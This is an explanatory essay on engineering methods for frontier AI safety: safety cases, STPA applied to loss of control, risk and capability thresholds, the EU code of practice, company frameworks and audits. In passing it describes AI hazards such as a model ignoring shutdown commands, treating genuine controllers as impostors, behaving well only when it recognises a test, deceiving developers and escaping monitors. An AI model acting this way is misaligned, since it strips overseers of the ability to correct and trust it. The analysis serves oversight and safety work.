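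The probabilities for the individual components have to come from judgement. Barrett and colleagues tested a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. They used language models in place of the experts so that others could repeat the process and inspect the reasoning. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may share mistakes. Barrett and colleagues found numerical confidence hard to establish, but thought trying to estimate it improved the safety case. For example, it helps a developer decide which doubts to investigate first, based on how much each could weaken the argument and how much work it would take to resolve.

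### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli and six colleagues, proposes a way to combine the two traditions. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects technical evidence about the AI with evidence about the people and organisations around it. A grounded one follows established safety practice by defining the context and matching the effort to the risk.

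The approach covers both narrow systems, such as a pedestrian detector, and products built on frontier models. In each case, the argument about the model is part of a larger argument about its use. For example, if a hospital gives doctors a general-purpose model, the developer's tests for deception could support a claim about the model. The hospital would still need evidence about how doctors check the model's advice, what happens when the model is unavailable and whether it works equally well for all patients.

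A "balanced" argument also lets the hospital avoid the dispute over concept creep, because it can include unfair treatment without calling it a safety hazard. It can also show where reducing one harm increases another. For instance, a stricter filter on medical advice may prevent some dangerous answers but leave patients who can't easily see a doctor with less help.

The approach is easiest to apply when someone is responsible for a particular use, as the hospital is. For the most serious risks, such as a model that deceives its developers, the larger argument still depends on evidence about the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand AI components as well as this requires, and structuring the safety case better does not provide that understanding.

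## Hazard analysis, risk limits and audits for frontier AI

A safety case depends on someone finding the hazards and deciding how much risk is acceptable, and on someone outside the company checking its claims. Researchers and governments have borrowed engineering methods for all three tasks, and some of these methods apply to frontier AI better than others.

### STPA and loss of control

Leveson's theory treats every accident as a loss of control, meaning a failure to keep a system within its safety constraints. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied her hazard analysis method, STPA, to loss of control over AI. They wanted to clarify the term, which people use for events as different as an AI suddenly escaping from a laboratory and society gradually coming to depend on AI and no longer supervising it.

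Official definitions of loss of control also differ. The *International AI Safety Report* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If a model ignores a stop command for an hour and staff then cut the power, the event probably meets the code's definition but not the report's.

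Barrett and colleagues studied a very simple control structure. A human controller, such as the staff of an AI service, supervises a process that contains an AI system. The controller sends commands, such as new instructions for the model or an emergency shutdown, and receives information about how the process behaves. The researchers went through this loop part by part, looking for ways in which the AI could cause it to fail:

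| Part of the loop | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The controller's rules for acting | The rules are missing or out of date, the staff depend on the AI too much to switch it off, the company drops a precaution after a quiet period, or the AI acts faster than people can respond |
| The controller's process model | The staff are wrong about the AI's goals or abilities, or do not know that it behaved well only because it recognised a test |
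| The AI in the controlled process | It ignores commands that conflict with its goals, or gives its goals the wrong priority |
| Commands and feedback | The AI rejects a genuine command by treating the controller as an impostor, or the feedback is false, missing or late |

Many of these causes would be familiar to investigators of ordinary accidents. Suppose an AI company uses a model to write code and requires its staff to approve every change. The model writes 500 changes a day but the staff can read only 50, so they soon start approving changes without reading them. An analyst can identify this hazard without knowing anything about the model's goals, and recommend limiting the model to as many changes as the staff can check.

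In a less familiar scenario, the AI understands the system's purpose better than its controller does and refuses a dangerous command. Engineers would need evidence that the AI's own process model was correct before they let it overrule anyone. The A320's software at Warsaw also kept the thrust reversers locked to protect the aircraft, but it was wrongly treating the aircraft as still in the air after it had landed.

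Barrett and colleagues tried their list of causes on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent monitors online chats for bomb threats. They found the list easy to use, and many of its entries applied. This is weak evidence because they also invented the case and did not compare STPA with other methods. Simon Mylius applied STPA to an AI system earlier in 2025 and concluded that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

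The study covers only systems in operation. It leaves out groups of AI agents, AI controllers, malicious people and models that change their own training. It also mostly leaves out the managers and regulators above the human controller, although the 737 MAX crashes showed how much those levels matter. Barrett and colleagues say their work does not address alignment, so it cannot reveal a model's goals.

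It is an open question whether the method would work for AI more capable than people. In its favour, Barrett and colleagues point out that engineers have used STPA on organisations in which one chief executive controls thousands of people who together know far more. But they accept that AI could differ in its speed and in the scale on which it could deceive people. They add that if no control structure could work, the analysis might at least show designers that they should not build the system. The analysts would have to notice the problem themselves, though, because an arrow labelled "shut down" on a diagram doesn't show whether the AI would obey the command.

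### Integrity levels and capability thresholds

Several AI companies use numbered or named levels that resemble the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel, and suggest that the industry write common standards for the hazards behind these levels, similar to ISO 26262 for cars. They also acknowledge engineers' long-standing reservations about SILs.

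A capability threshold determines when a safeguard is required, like a rule that every resin vessel above a certain size must have an emergency shutdown. A SIL limits how often that shutdown may fail.

| | SIL | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it settles | How dependably a safeguard must work | When a model needs stronger safeguards |
| Where it starts | The accident rate that people will tolerate | What the model can do |
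| Example | The shutdown must fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands | A model that gives significant help with biological weapons needs stronger protections |

Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025). Biosafety levels are a closer comparison than SILs, because they match a laboratory's precautions to the danger of the germs inside it. They are also much older than the AI levels, so laboratories have had decades to learn which precautions work.

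A company can therefore meet its own framework by installing the required safeguards without setting a target for how often they may fail. Such a target would be harder to set than one for a valve. A stuck valve doesn't make valves in other plants stick, but someone who finds a request that gets past a model's protections can publish it, and it may then work for everyone.

### Setting a risk limit first

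*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes connecting capability thresholds to the kind of risk limits used in other industries. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. For example, British nuclear regulators treat a plant's annual risk of killing any given member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

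Their method has four steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Map the ways in which a model could cause the harm.
3. Estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.
4. Make that ability the capability threshold, and choose safeguards that should bring the risk back below the limit.

The company can then make most of its decisions by testing what a model can do, which is much easier than estimating the risk from scratch each time. Koessler and colleagues give a smaller role to compute thresholds, which use the amount of computation in a model's training as a sign of its abilities. They consider these thresholds useful for deciding which models to examine, but too crude for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risk".

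A risk limit has advantages over a capability threshold chosen directly. Hacking ability and knowledge of viruses have no common unit, but a company can compare the expected deaths or financial losses from each and spend its safety budget where it helps most. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable. A risk limit also makes the company consider how likely harm is. Koessler and colleagues say that companies have mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster, which may make some thresholds too strict.

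The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is divided between AI companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. A company also has a reason to produce a low estimate if a high one would stop a release. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them for now. A company that exceeded a limit might have to tell its board or run more tests, for example. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it also lets a company ignore an inconvenient one.

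Other industries do not provide a ready-made limit either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit for AI.

Whoever sets a risk limit also has to decide which hazards it covers. American space launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total allowed risk about the same. An AI company with ten equal but separate limits could stay within each one and still accept a total risk ten times as high as any single limit.

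Risk estimates also depend on the baseline. For an existing danger such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count only the risk that the new model adds. But if every company includes its rivals' models in the baseline, each can say that its own model adds almost nothing, even if the models together add a great deal. Ziosi and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework already uses added risk explicitly and that some others seem to.

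### A chain of probabilities

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of very rare accidents with probabilistic risk assessment. They divide an accident into a series of events, estimate the probability of each and multiply the probabilities together. Koessler and colleagues suggest a similar method for biological attacks, with a different assessor for each stage, partly to make it harder for a company to steer the result.

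They give no probabilities, so the figures here are invented. Suppose one group a year makes a serious attempt at such an attack. Each figure is the group's chance of completing a stage once it has completed the ones before:

| Stage | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a workable plan | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Obtaining the material | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Producing enough of it | 0.1 | 0.4 |
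| Preparing it for use | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Releasing it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All five stages | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The model adds 0.007 successful attacks a year, or seven per 1,000 years. If the government allows an added risk of one in 1,000 a year, the safeguards have to cut the model's contribution by a factor of seven, so they can fail against at most one group in seven. Unlike a capability threshold, a SIL provides this kind of figure.

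By the rule of three, a company could support that claim with about 20 independent attempts by testers as capable as the real attackers, if none succeeded. If the limit were one in a million, the safeguards could fail against at most one group in 7,000. That is within the SIL 3 range, and the company would need about 21,000 such attempts to show it by testing.

The result is very sensitive to errors in the estimates. If every figure in the right-hand column is twice what it should be, the true chance of success is one in 4,000, and if every figure is half what it should be, the true chance is about one in four. Independent errors partly cancel out, and would typically make the result wrong by a factor of about five. This is another reason to use a separate assessor for each stage, since one person who overrates the model will probably do so at every stage.

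The stages are also not independent. A group that has completed the first three is probably more skilled than average, so an assessor who pictures an average group will underestimate its chance of completing the later ones. Doubling the number of groups that try each year doubles the risk, but nobody outside the intelligence services has a good idea of that number.

Even so, the chain helps show which evidence would be most useful. In this example, the model affects production most. If an experiment showed that it raised the chance of success there to only 0.2, the added risk would fall from 0.007 to 0.003. A more precise estimate of the chance of finding a plan would change the answer much less.

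Loss of control is harder to analyse in this way because there are no past human attempts to use as a baseline, and researchers do not agree on the stages. Barrett and colleagues cite researchers who think the classic method cannot handle complex systems that contain AI and want either new versions of it or a different approach, such as STPA.

### The European code and the companies' frameworks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter follows the usual order of risk management. Developers identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce those that are not.

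The code also adopts the engineering definition of risk. Under the Act, as Koessler and colleagues note, measures in such codes should take account of the "severity and probability" of the risks, and the code calls for developers to estimate both. But developers may define their acceptable levels of risk mainly by what a model can do, which is close to the compromise that Koessler and colleagues recommended.

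Unlike IEC 61508, which begins with a particular piece of equipment, the code begins with a model that may have thousands of uses. Habli's rule about naming a context is hardest to follow for such a model, and the code relies on the developer to imagine the contexts that matter.

Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, including Guide 51 and ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices. The standards describe how to search for risks, whereas the frameworks mostly begin with a fixed list of risks, such as weapons and hacking. A company that fully follows its framework could miss a hazard that isn't on the list.

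The frameworks also tie their thresholds only loosely to risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies rarely explained how a test result translated into a likelihood or severity of harm. It was also unclear whether a given level for weapons represented as much risk as the same level for AI research. In functional safety, by contrast, two different safety functions rated "SIL 3" at least have the same target.

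Another gap concerns comparisons with similar systems. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device, but only after systematically examining how the differences could create hazards. Anthropic and Meta also compare a model with others to decide which tests to run, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the companies examined the differences in the same way. Boeing's use of the tanker's record to support MCAS on the 737 MAX shows why companies should examine them.

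The frameworks improve on the general standards in some respects. Some companies run quick tests for early signs of a dangerous ability and investigate further only if they find any. Several frameworks provide for outside testing. Some also have procedures for reporting serious incidents, which Guide 51 and ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, do not explicitly cover. This last advantage is limited, because aviation and medical device regulators have long required such reports.

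### Auditing the developers

A framework has little value if nobody checks whether the company follows it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine both the models and the companies. The auditors would interview staff and have access to confidential material such as training records and board minutes. They would check the company's own claims and also judge its practices against the law and industry best practice, so a company could not pass by promising very little.

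The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, the near-term goal for leading developers, they see more for themselves and assess the whole organisation. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The levels grade how far outsiders can trust an audit, which makes them different from SILs despite the similar name. A thorough audit could conclude with high assurance that a model's safeguards are poor.

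Brundage and colleagues take several of their lessons from safety-critical engineering, such as examining the organisation as well as the technology and treating near misses as warnings. They also want auditors to read a company's hazard analyses and safety cases as well as its test results.

Brundage and colleagues' strongest example is again the 737 MAX. The FAA had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% reported "undue pressure" from managers and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors must be independent of the company and expert enough to disagree with it. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and research into ways of paying auditors that make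 them less dependent on the companies they examine.

Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, and could gain from a larger market for audits. But the Boeing case still supports their argument for independence.

### The American commitments

In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

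| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls, and try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such access is a recognisable hazard, and the break-ins during tests earlier in 2026 were examples of it. But Stan points out that the auditors have no set date to finish their work.

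Auditors have asked for stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both articles come from people whose firms sell audits, but the problem is real, because a company that can choose any auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditing of company accounts, which could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation.

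Functional safety already has rules for independent assessment, and the comparison shows what the accord lacks:

| | IEC 61508 | Frontier AI auditing proposal | American accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | A colleague from outside the project at the lowest level, a separate organisation at the highest | An independent organisation | An external auditor that the company hires |
| Against what | The requirements of the standard | The company's claims, the law and best practice | Internal standards due in January 2027 |
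| When | Throughout the life cycle | Regularly, after major changes, and through continuous monitoring | No date for finishing |

The accord looks as strict as the highest level of IEC 61508 on independence, since both call for an assessor from outside the company, but it is much weaker on what the assessor has to check. An assessor of a SIL 4 shutdown system can ask for the hazard analysis, the target failure rate and evidence for each requirement, and can reject the system if any of these is missing. The AI companies have agreed to hire their auditors a month before their minimum internal standards are due. If those standards require a company to monitor its models but set no limit on how many escape attempts the monitor may miss, an auditor could correctly report that the company complies even if the monitor misses half of them.
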